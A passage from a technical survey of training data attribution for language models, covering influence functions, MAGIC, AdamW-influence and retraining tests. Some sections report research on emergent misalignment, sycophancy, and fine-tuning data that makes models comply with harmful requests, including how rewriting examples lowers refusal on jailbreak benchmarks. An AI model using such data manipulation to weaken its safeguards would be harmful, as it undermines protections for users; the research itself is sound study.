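Suppose a model has two parameters, one that helps with any sentence about injuries and one that helps match a reflexive to its noun. "The boy hurt himself" has the gradient (2, 1) and "The boy hurt herself" has (2, −1). A training sentence about an injury, with gradient (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.89 with both, so its contrast, the difference between the two cosines, is 0. A training sentence with a well-matched reflexive, with gradient (0, 1), has cosines of 0.45 and −0.45, so its contrast is 0.89. Ranking by cosine with the correct sentence alone would put the injury sentence first.

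The subtraction made a large difference for reflexives and negative polarity items. For the other two patterns and for facts, using the correct sentence alone gave a similar ranking. This matters because someone tracing an ordinary output rarely has a matching wrong version to subtract.

### Precision in the top ten

Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (the simpler form of EK-FAC). The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that have the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

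| Pattern | Gradient similarity (%) | TrackStar (%) | K-FAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Existential "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question words | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC is the best of the three for every pattern. For facts, TrackStar is slightly ahead, but its precision is only 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, where a hit has to contain both names. Even these figures probably overstate its precision, because the sample for each fact included all of the relevant sentences and 5 million others, which made the relevant ones roughly 30 to 40 times as common as in the full corpus. On the other hand, if many of the facts changed by accident, their answers never depended on the deleted sentences, and even a good score would not be expected to find those sentences.

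BM25 found reflexives with 100% precision, but the test makes this almost inevitable. Subtracting the keyword score for "The boy hurt herself" from the score for "The boy hurt himself" leaves only the difference between the scores for "himself" and "herself", and any sentence containing "himself" counts as a hit. For facts, the same subtraction leaves only the answer's name, so BM25 cannot distinguish a sentence with both names from a sentence with one. It did much better when it used the correct sentence alone. BM25 also did as well as K-FAC on question words, which is odd because "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?" contain the same words and BM25 ignores word order. As Yu and colleagues point out, the benchmarks where BM25 wins differ in several ways from those where it loses, so the result on any one benchmark is little evidence of why BM25 won or lost.

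The choice of approximation changes individual scores more than it changes precision. In a small comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues also computed K-FAC scores as Grosse and colleagues did, by compressing the query gradients instead of the training gradients. Scores from the two versions had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75, but their precision differed by at most 6 points. Leaving out EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction made almost no difference.

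A score can have high precision without finding what the model learned from. The scores found reflexive sentences considerably more often in models trained on less text. But for the model trained on 68 million tokens, deleting those sentences raised accuracy on reflexives from 58.1% to 61.7%, so it had apparently learned nothing useful from them. Sindlinger and colleagues also compared questions the model had learned to answer from the deleted sentences with questions it had not. Precision was usually higher for the learned ones, as it should be, but the gap was small for reflexives and question words. For these patterns, the scores seem largely to find sentences that resemble the query, whether or not the model learned from them.

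### Related constructions and single names

Most of the top-ranked sentences that lack the pattern are still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", one might be "The boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive but has a pronoun that matches "boy". For negative polarity items, some contain a negation or a negative polarity item, but not both.

The sentences that have the pattern tend to contain the same word as the query. With K-FAC and the largest corpus, 96% of the hits for reflexives and 79% of those for negative polarity items did. A query with "anymore" thus mostly brings up other sentences with "anymore", and only occasionally one with "ever". So there is little sign that the model treats these words as one category, though shared words alone may raise the score.

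For facts, 66% of the texts in K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia name only one of the two entities, while 19% name both. Chang and colleagues had already found that influential passages often do not state the fact. About 22% of K-FAC's top ten are fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these name one of the right entities. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to unit length, which lets a single name dominate the gradient of a very short text. A smaller group expresses the right relation but for a different entity, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany when the query is about France.

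### Errors or real support

The second step of the experiment doesn't show whether these sentences are errors. It shows that the deleted sentences are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. To choose "himself" after "boy", a model must have been trained on the word "himself" and have learned that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. It could learn the second part from "The boy hurt his knee", in which case a high score for that sentence would be correct.

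Earlier experiments of this kind give reason to expect such indirect support. Filtered corpus training, described in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), removes the direct examples of a construction and trains on the rest. Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, lost relatively little accuracy, so they must have learned much of the grammar from other sentences, which the experiments did not identify.

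Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find them and then retrained without them. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, starting from different random parameters. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used EK-FAC to score every sentence by its effect on

−log σ(m)

where m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the wrong one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns m into a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is a contrast between the two sentences, like the one above, but it gives little weight to pairs that the model already gets clearly right.

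They then discarded all the sentences containing the pattern itself, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained from the same starting parameters on the rest of the data in the same order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for all 15 patterns in all five models. The average extra drop in accuracy ranged from 3 to 44 points, depending on the pattern, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the drop from removing the sentences selected with BM25.

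Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern and 0.3 points on any other, so the method is unlikely to have simply selected generally useful text.

Five patterns had at least 60,000 direct examples, enough for Dai and colleagues to compare direct and indirect support. Removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the high-scoring sentences without the pattern. However, the direct examples were chosen at random, and many others remained in the corpus. A fairer comparison would remove the highest-scoring direct examples.

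This is strong evidence that high-scoring sentences without a pattern can help a model learn it, but only for groups of 60,000 sentences, where many errors among the top ten would hardly affect the result. The largest losses also tended to occur for patterns the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues concede that in these cases, removing data may just shift a preference for certain sentence templates.

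The same high-scoring sentence can count as a direct example in one study and indirect evidence in another, depending on how narrowly each defines the pattern. One of Dai and colleagues' patterns involves a reflexive whose subject contains a relative clause, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". They count "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect evidence because it has no relative clause, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues' filter would delete it as a direct example of a reflexive. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters missed.

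For facts, the best evidence comes from *Rewriting History* by Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025). They took early checkpoints of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, changed the documents each model had seen just before it first learned a set of facts, and repeated that stretch of training. When they replaced the documents containing both names in a fact, up to 4.7% of the data, accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. When they replaced every document containing either name, the model did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

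Documents with only one name therefore seem to matter. But this second intervention replaced 17% to 44% of the data, and a model that is no longer trained on text about Warsaw has little chance to learn anything about it. The experiment shows that such documents help a model learn a fact, but not that they contain evidence for it. Nadkarni and colleagues also note that the model could have learned part of a fact from earlier data, which they left unchanged.

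A document that contains only one of a fact's two names could still help by making that name a more likely answer. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on Wikipedia and fitted a curve for the chance of a correct answer on BEAR, given the number of sentences that contain both names. For every model, the curve gives about 12% when there are no such sentences, more than blind guessing among some 30 names would achieve. They suggest that models make educated guesses or learn from related facts, although their count also misses some sentences that state a fact in other words. If a model answers "Buenos Aires" partly because it has read the name so often, even the text "Buenos Aires, October 23." supports that answer, but it supports "Buenos Aires" in the same way as an answer to any other question.

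Sindlinger and colleagues' filter deletes single-name sentences when the name is rare, so they treat many of these sentences as part of the support for a fact. But they count the same sentences as misses when they calculate precision. The 26% for Wikipedia therefore includes only sentences with both names, and the share of top-ranked sentences that helped the model is probably higher. To find out how much higher, one could delete the top-ranked single-name sentences, retrain, and compare the result with deleting random sentences that contain the same name.

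### Replacing the query with a concept

The contrast score removes what two sentences have in common, but it still starts from sentences with specific wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that this is why influence functions often return text that merely looks like the query. Their method starts from a concept inside the model instead, much as Chen and colleagues started from an induction head.

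Let a(x) be the list of the model's activations for a text x at a chosen layer. Researchers can often find a direction v in these activations that corresponds to a trait, like Coalson and colleagues' toxicity direction. The strength of the trait in a text is then the dot product

f(x) = v · a(x)

and a training example d gets the score

−∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of f(x) with respect to the model's parameters. As in Chen and colleagues' score, this takes the place of the query gradient, the curvature comes from EK-FAC, and a positive score means that more weight on d should strengthen the trait. The text x still plays a part, but its exact wording no longer defines the goal.

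Kowal and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning, not pretraining. Half of the answers in each of their four datasets, which covered political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school maths, were harmful or wrong. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, removed the examples with the highest scores for "evil" or for sycophancy, and fine-tuned again. Another language model then rated the models' answers from 0 to 100.

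For the "evil" trait in Qwen, removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced the rating more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions, on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked examples raised the rating. On the insecure code, the "evil" rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on a high-scoring subset. For sycophancy in Qwen, Concept Influence also outperformed ordinary influence functions, but a simpler method did best on two of the datasets. The abstract on FAR.AI's page for the paper claims only "comparable performance to classical influence functions".

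The simplest alternative, which Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter, uses no gradients and ranks each example by v · a(d), the strength of the trait in its own text. They derive it from Concept Influence by replacing the curvature and the other matrices with the identity and dropping the comparison with the model's own answer. The filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, excluding the time to estimate the curvature. The filter worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the maths data, it sometimes failed completely, probably because a wrong sum does not look evil even if training on it makes the model evil.

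The vector filter, which needs little compute, did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2% to 3% of them toxic. This raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same score of 67 with an "evil" rating of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when both methods kept very little data, and better when both kept more than 10%.

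These results support using a concept as the query when researchers already have a reliable direction for it. Finding such a direction is realistic for broad traits such as malice or flattery, but much harder for a single fact, such as the birthplace of a minor poet. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest trying the method in their own setting. For the grammatical patterns, researchers could use the same pairs of models to test whether a concept direction finds examples with "ever" for a query with "anymore", or still finds mostly examples with "anymore".

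## How far influence estimates fall from the true effect of removal

Sindlinger and colleagues could check whether the top-ranked sentences had the right property, but not whether any single score was accurate. Checking a score requires measuring the example's effect and comparing it with the estimate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in short training runs, including continued pretraining of GPT-2 and fine-tuning of Llama 3.2-1B.

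### Leaving one example out of one step

They measured the effect of a training example d as follows:

1. Train the model and record every batch.
2. Return to a step that used d, and repeat it without d.
3. Replay all the later steps with the same batches.
4. Subtract the original model's final query loss from the new one.

Because everything else stays fixed, the difference comes almost entirely from d. But the measure is narrower than the leave-one-out effect. If the model goes through its data once, the two are the same apart from the fixed batches and starting point. In this experiment, GPT-2 went through its data three times, and the measure leaves d out of only one of those passes.

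The formula from Wang and colleagues, given in the discussion of ORCA above, estimates the effect without replaying any training. It tracks how the small shift in the parameters caused by removing d carries through all the later steps. A single backward pass through the training record gives a score for every example. Deng and colleagues call this SGD-influence because it assumes the model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

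### Why the optimiser matters

Most language models train with AdamW instead. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Apart from a small shrinkage of the weights, it moves the parameter by

−η m / √v

after correcting m and v for having started at zero. Removing an example changes both averages, and they carry the change into later steps.

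This can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose the gradient along one parameter is 4 at the first step and 1 at the second, and that removing d lowers only the first gradient, to 3. Under plain gradient descent, the parameter moves 5η with d and 4η without it. AdamW moves the parameter by η at the first step in both cases, because m/√v is 4/4 with d and 3/3 without it. At the second step, with the settings that Deng and colleagues used for small image networks, it moves the parameter 0.84η with d and 0.88η without it, because the larger first gradient inflates v. Removing d therefore makes the parameter move slightly further under AdamW, but less far under plain gradient descent.

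Deng and colleagues' corrected method, AdamW-influence, jointly tracks changes in the parameters, m, and v. It needs about three times the memory and computation of SGD-influence. For language models, they could track only a small random subset of the parameters at a time, so they averaged the scores from ten such subsets.

### Correlations before and after the correction

The table gives the average rank correlation between estimated and measured effects.

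| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 65,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 65,000 tokens | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, 262,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2, 262,000 tokens | 0.00001 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 examples | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 examples | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
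| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 examples | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction raises every correlation in the table by 74% to 107%. It helps because it matches the optimizer used in training, and it can do worse when the optimizer is different. When Deng and colleagues trained a small image network with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached a correlation of 0.71 and AdamW-influence only 0.05.

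Each language-model figure is based on 50 training examples, and the training runs were short. GPT-2 trained for 48 steps on the smaller dataset and 96 on the larger one. Llama trained for 64 steps, although its learning rate was scheduled to take 100 steps to reach the values in the table. For comparison, the models that Chang and colleagues studied with TrackStar had trained for 187,000 steps.

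### How the error builds up

AdamW-influence still treats the response to a removal as linear at every step. Deng and colleagues show that, for parameter i, the error this adds at one step grows in proportion to

η (‖Δ‖² / √vᵢ + (HΔ)ᵢ² / vᵢ)

where Δ is the predicted shift in the parameters and H is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. Both terms contain the square of the shift, and the shift is itself roughly proportional to the learning rate. If nothing else changes, halving the learning rate therefore halves the effect but cuts the error to about an eighth, so the error relative to the effect falls to a quarter.

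The errors also accumulate over the steps that follow an example, so estimates are worst for examples the model saw early. On small image networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, at all three learning rates shown. The GPT-2 results are consistent with this. At the highest learning rate, doubling the length of each passage lowered the correlation only from 0.73 to 0.67, but then doubling the number of passages, which also doubled the number of steps, lowered it to 0.33.

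The learning rate and the number of steps do not fully explain the differences in correlation, because Llama had lower correlations than GPT-2 even at smaller learning rates and with a similar number of steps. Llama is also about ten times as large, each random subset covered less of it, and its queries came from a summarisation task unlike its training data. Deng and colleagues do not separate these causes.

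A researcher can evaluate the error formula without retraining, so it could help decide which influence scores to distrust. On two small image networks, the formula's sum over the remaining steps had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured error for about 5,000 examples, but nobody has tested it on a language model.

### Looking a few steps ahead

If errors accumulate over training steps, a score that covers only the next few steps may select better data than one that covers the whole run. Deng and colleagues tested this by comparing two methods. "Online" selection scores each candidate batch during training and keeps the examples predicted to help most K steps later. "Offline" selection scores all the data after a complete run and then trains again on the best examples.

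When Llama 3.2-1B was fine-tuned on half of the candidates from an instruction dataset, selecting them with online AdamW-influence gave a test perplexity of 1.89, compared with 1.96 for offline AdamW-influence, 2.03 for online SGD-influence and 2.15 for offline TracIn. When 80% of the candidates were kept, online and offline AdamW-influence gave almost equal perplexities (1.93 and 1.94). On a small image network, the best K rose from 5 to 10 to 25 as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001, as the error analysis predicts.

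Offline selection has another handicap, because once the model trains on the selected half, it no longer follows the path for which the scores were computed. The comparison has no run on randomly selected data, so it ranks the methods without showing how much any of them improves on random selection. A short horizon suits data selection much better than attribution, because someone asking where a finished model learned a skill cannot shorten the distance between an early document and the end of training.

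### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes most of these approximations. Once the seed and the order of the data are fixed, training is a single calculation that starts from the weight of each document and ends with the query loss. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the query loss with respect to each document's weight. It starts from the query gradient at the final parameters and works backwards through the training steps, adding up each document's contribution. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so it saves a few and recomputes the rest.

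The predicted effect of removing a group of documents is minus the sum of their derivatives. To test this, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random parts of the data, retrained with the same seed and order, and correlated the predicted query losses with the measured ones. With 1% of the data removed, the average rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Google's language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA, where TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

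*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) measured MAGIC's accuracy again, using 300 retrained models per setting. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both removal levels.

These figures are not directly comparable with those from Deng and colleagues, who approximated the curvature, tracked only some of the parameters, and measured the much smaller effect of leaving one example out of one step. MAGIC also requires "smooth" training, in which a small change to a document's weight has a predictable effect. Many standard training setups are not smooth, and no method that simply adds up scores can work well on them. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore added a small constant inside the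 square root in the optimiser's formula. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the data used in those steps.

The main obstacle to using MAGIC is computation, since each query takes three to five times as much as training the model. Running it on the 5,415 facts that Chang and colleagues traced would take as much computation as 16,000 to 27,000 pretraining runs. But a whole task can count as one query if the researcher averages the loss over its examples, as Han and Tsvetkov did. MAGIC could then score the entire corpus for that task with the compute of a few pretraining runs.

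One backward pass can also handle a weighted mixture of queries. Chen and colleagues use this to estimate influence for many queries with fewer passes, but the estimates lose much of their accuracy. For 500 queries on the children's-story model, 100 passes gave a correlation of 0.55 and 50 passes gave 0.39.

### A different model from every seed

MAGIC's near-perfect correlations depend on retraining with the same seed. A model trained on the same data from a different random start, or in a different order, gives different answers. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of a prediction p into two parts:

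(p − average of f)² + variance of f

where f is the query loss after retraining, and the average and variance run over seeds. A better method can reduce only the first part. Fixing the seed removes the second, but the result then describes one particular training run. Someone who wants to know what a document usually teaches a model has to average over several seeds and pay for each of them.

Seed variation also limits what retraining can measure. Suppose the query loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing a document raises the loss by 0.0001 on average. Measuring that rise with a standard error half its size would take 320,000 training runs with the document and another 320,000 without it.

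Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that influence should describe the whole range of models that a dataset can produce, not just the average one. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted it only modestly but made the retrained models disagree far more, so a score based on the average would rank that second point low. Their demonstrations use small networks and datasets. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that classical influence functions approximate the path-following calculation when training is long enough, without the usual requirement that the loss have a single minimum. This gives some theoretical support for using influence functions on neural networks, but it does not establish how long training must be.

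Ordinary scores also vary between runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn change substantially when the training data are reshuffled. In one case, an example scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared later. Both scores could be right for their own runs, since the order of training changes an example's effect, but neither reliably predicts the effect in another run.

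### Groups of documents

Even when the effect of removing each document is known exactly, adding up these effects can badly underestimate the effect of removing the whole group. Suppose n documents state a fact and the model's loss on the fact is 1/(n + 1). With ten documents, the loss is 1/11. Removing any one of them raises it to 1/10, an increase of 1/110, so the ten separate effects add up to 1/11. Removing all ten raises the loss to 1, an increase of 10/11, which is ten times that sum.

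MAGIC's estimates on CIFAR-10 become less accurate as more data are removed, probably because training examples interact. Its derivatives are exact, so most of the remaining error must come from adding them up as if each example acted alone.

Random removal is also an easy test because a random 1% of a corpus contains few documents on any one subject, whereas the top-ranked documents for a query tend to resemble each other and so can stand in for one another. A method could predict the effect of random removals well and still be wrong about removing its own top-ranked documents, which is the removal that matters most. It could also overestimate the effect of removing them. Deleting the top tenth of the sequences did not stop induction heads from forming, because the rest of the corpus contained plenty of similar text.

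### Bayesian influence functions

In the toy network of Lee and colleagues, "dog" first helped the model with "sparrow" and later hurt it, so no single number could describe its influence. They explain such reversals with Bayesian influence functions, which avoid the inverse Hessian. Instead of one set of trained parameters, these functions consider many nearby settings, giving more weight to those that fit the training data well. The influence of document d on query q is

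−Cov(L(d), L(q))

where L is the loss and the covariance runs over those settings. If settings that predict d well also tend to predict q well, the covariance is positive, and extra weight on d should lower the query loss. The formula works where the loss is flat and before training has reached a minimum, two situations in which the classical formula breaks down. When the classical assumptions do hold, the two agree for large datasets.

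Now suppose a model is moving from one way of solving a task to another, and a share p of the weight is on settings that use the new way. The covariance is then the average covariance within each group of settings, plus

p (1 − p) × (difference in average loss on d) × (difference in average loss on q)

If the new way lowers the loss on document d by 1 and the loss on query q by 2, this term is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.02 when p is 0.01. The term is negative if the new way lowers one loss and raises the other. Influence can therefore peak or change sign during a transition, even for the same document and query.

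Researchers sample the nearby settings by taking noisy training steps around a checkpoint, with a penalty for moving too far away. They have to choose the strength of that penalty, much as they choose the amount of damping. Lee and colleagues checked the scores against retraining only in the toy network. In language models, they show that the scores change at known stages of learning, which is weaker evidence that the scores predict the effect of removing text.

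### Tests on 7-billion-parameter models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples and tested whether influence scores could find the harmful examples behind a harmful answer. With 20 harmful examples among 40, the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was harmful 92.5% to 95% of the time, depending on the method. With 20 among 250, the rate fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, below the 8% expected from random choice. RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations, still reached 97.7%.

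There is good reason to expect the harmful examples to rank highly here, although finding expected examples is not the same as predicting the effect of removing them. Llama 2 complied with about 90% of harmful requests after training on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, but with only 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone. The harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group, yet the scores failed to identify them. Results below chance suggest a systematic bias, not just noise. Li and colleagues' formulas do not scale gradients to unit length, so a few harmless examples with long gradients may have dominated the rankings.

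Their explanations for the failure are less convincing. They argue that the Hessian of such a model has few directions with any curvature, so damping makes its inverse almost a multiple of the identity matrix. But training gradients tend to lie in those few directions, where the inverse Hessian can still matter a great deal. They also find that fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data moves the parameters equally far (0.13 in both cases), and conclude that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour. But this compares only the distance moved, while an influence function also uses the direction, through the dot product with the query gradient.

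### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested removal directly on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to score fine-tuning examples by their effect on abstention, meaning the model's willingness to say that a question has no reliable answer. They took the 2.5% of examples with the highest scores ("helpful") and the 2.5% with the lowest ("harmful"), and retrained the model after deleting them or doubling their weight. They kept the data in the same order and used random selections as a control.

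The effects of both changes were unstable during training and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. Luo and colleagues then kept the selected questions but replaced the answers with either refusals or attempts to answer. This changed abstention strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting the answers to random questions did.

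The experiment was repeated with refusals of unsafe requests in OLMo2-7B. The table shows scores on two safety tests, where higher is safer. "Helpful" examples are those whose original answers should make the model refuse more.

| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | Helpful | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Deleted | Harmful | 0.784 | 0.825 |
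| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | Helpful | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Weight doubled | Harmful | 0.784 | 0.863 |
| Weight doubled | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Helpful | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | Helpful | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Deleting the supposedly helpful examples and deleting the supposedly harmful ones gave identical scores on both tests. On HarmBench, doubling the weights had the opposite of the predicted effects. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, but it did not always matter much which examples were rewritten. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones.

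Luo and colleagues note that rewriting an answer does not test the influence estimate, because the new answer has a new gradient. Their result suggests that the scores identify questions related to the behaviour, where a different answer would teach the model something different. When they used Bayesian influence functions to compare the original and rewritten answers during fine-tuning, the answers rewritten to abstain scored higher throughout. This confirms the direction of the change in the training signal, but does not measure the effect of deleting examples.

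Rosser and Lee also found deletion disappointing. In their post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, they removed fine-tuning examples linked to habits of OLMo models, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering and retraining had very little effect on most of these habits, whichever attribution method they tried. A reader disputed the bold-text result in a comment on the post, reporting that removing bold formatting from the right data did help in a quick replication.

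These failures seem to conflict with MAGIC's correlation of 0.97 on a fine-tuned language model, but the tests differ. MAGIC predicts small changes in loss, while Luo and colleagues count how often a model abstains or refuses. They also scored their examples with EK-FAC, which did no better than chance in MAGIC's test on Gemma-2B. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy in the experiments by Ruis and colleagues, who removed a larger share of smaller datasets. Running MAGIC on the abstention task would help to show whether the failures come from the estimates or from deletion itself. This would take only about three to five times the compute of one fine-tuning run, because the abstention queries form a single average.

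### The largest models and datasets checked by retraining

Gemma-2B appears to be the largest language model for which anyone has quantitatively compared predicted removal effects with measured ones. It was fine-tuned on about 270,000 examples, or roughly 90 million tokens, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Researchers have deleted top-ranked examples from the fine-tuning data of larger models, up to Llama 3.1 8B in Kowal et al., but they checked whether a behaviour changed, not whether it changed by the predicted amount.

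Retraining experiments on pretraining data have used smaller models. Coalson and colleagues removed whole documents from a billion-token corpus for a model with 160 million parameters, and left selected tokens out of the loss for one with 410 million. The deletion experiments for induction heads also used models with at most 160 million parameters. Nadkarni and colleagues changed the pretraining data of a 7-billion-parameter model, but they chose the documents by the names in them rather than by influence.

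Influence searches have been run on much larger models and datasets. TrackStar searched 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, nearly 2,000 times as much text as Gemma-2B's fine-tuning set. Grosse and colleagues estimated influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they checked their estimates only at 810 million parameters, and compared them with the proximal Bregman response function rather than with the results of retraining.
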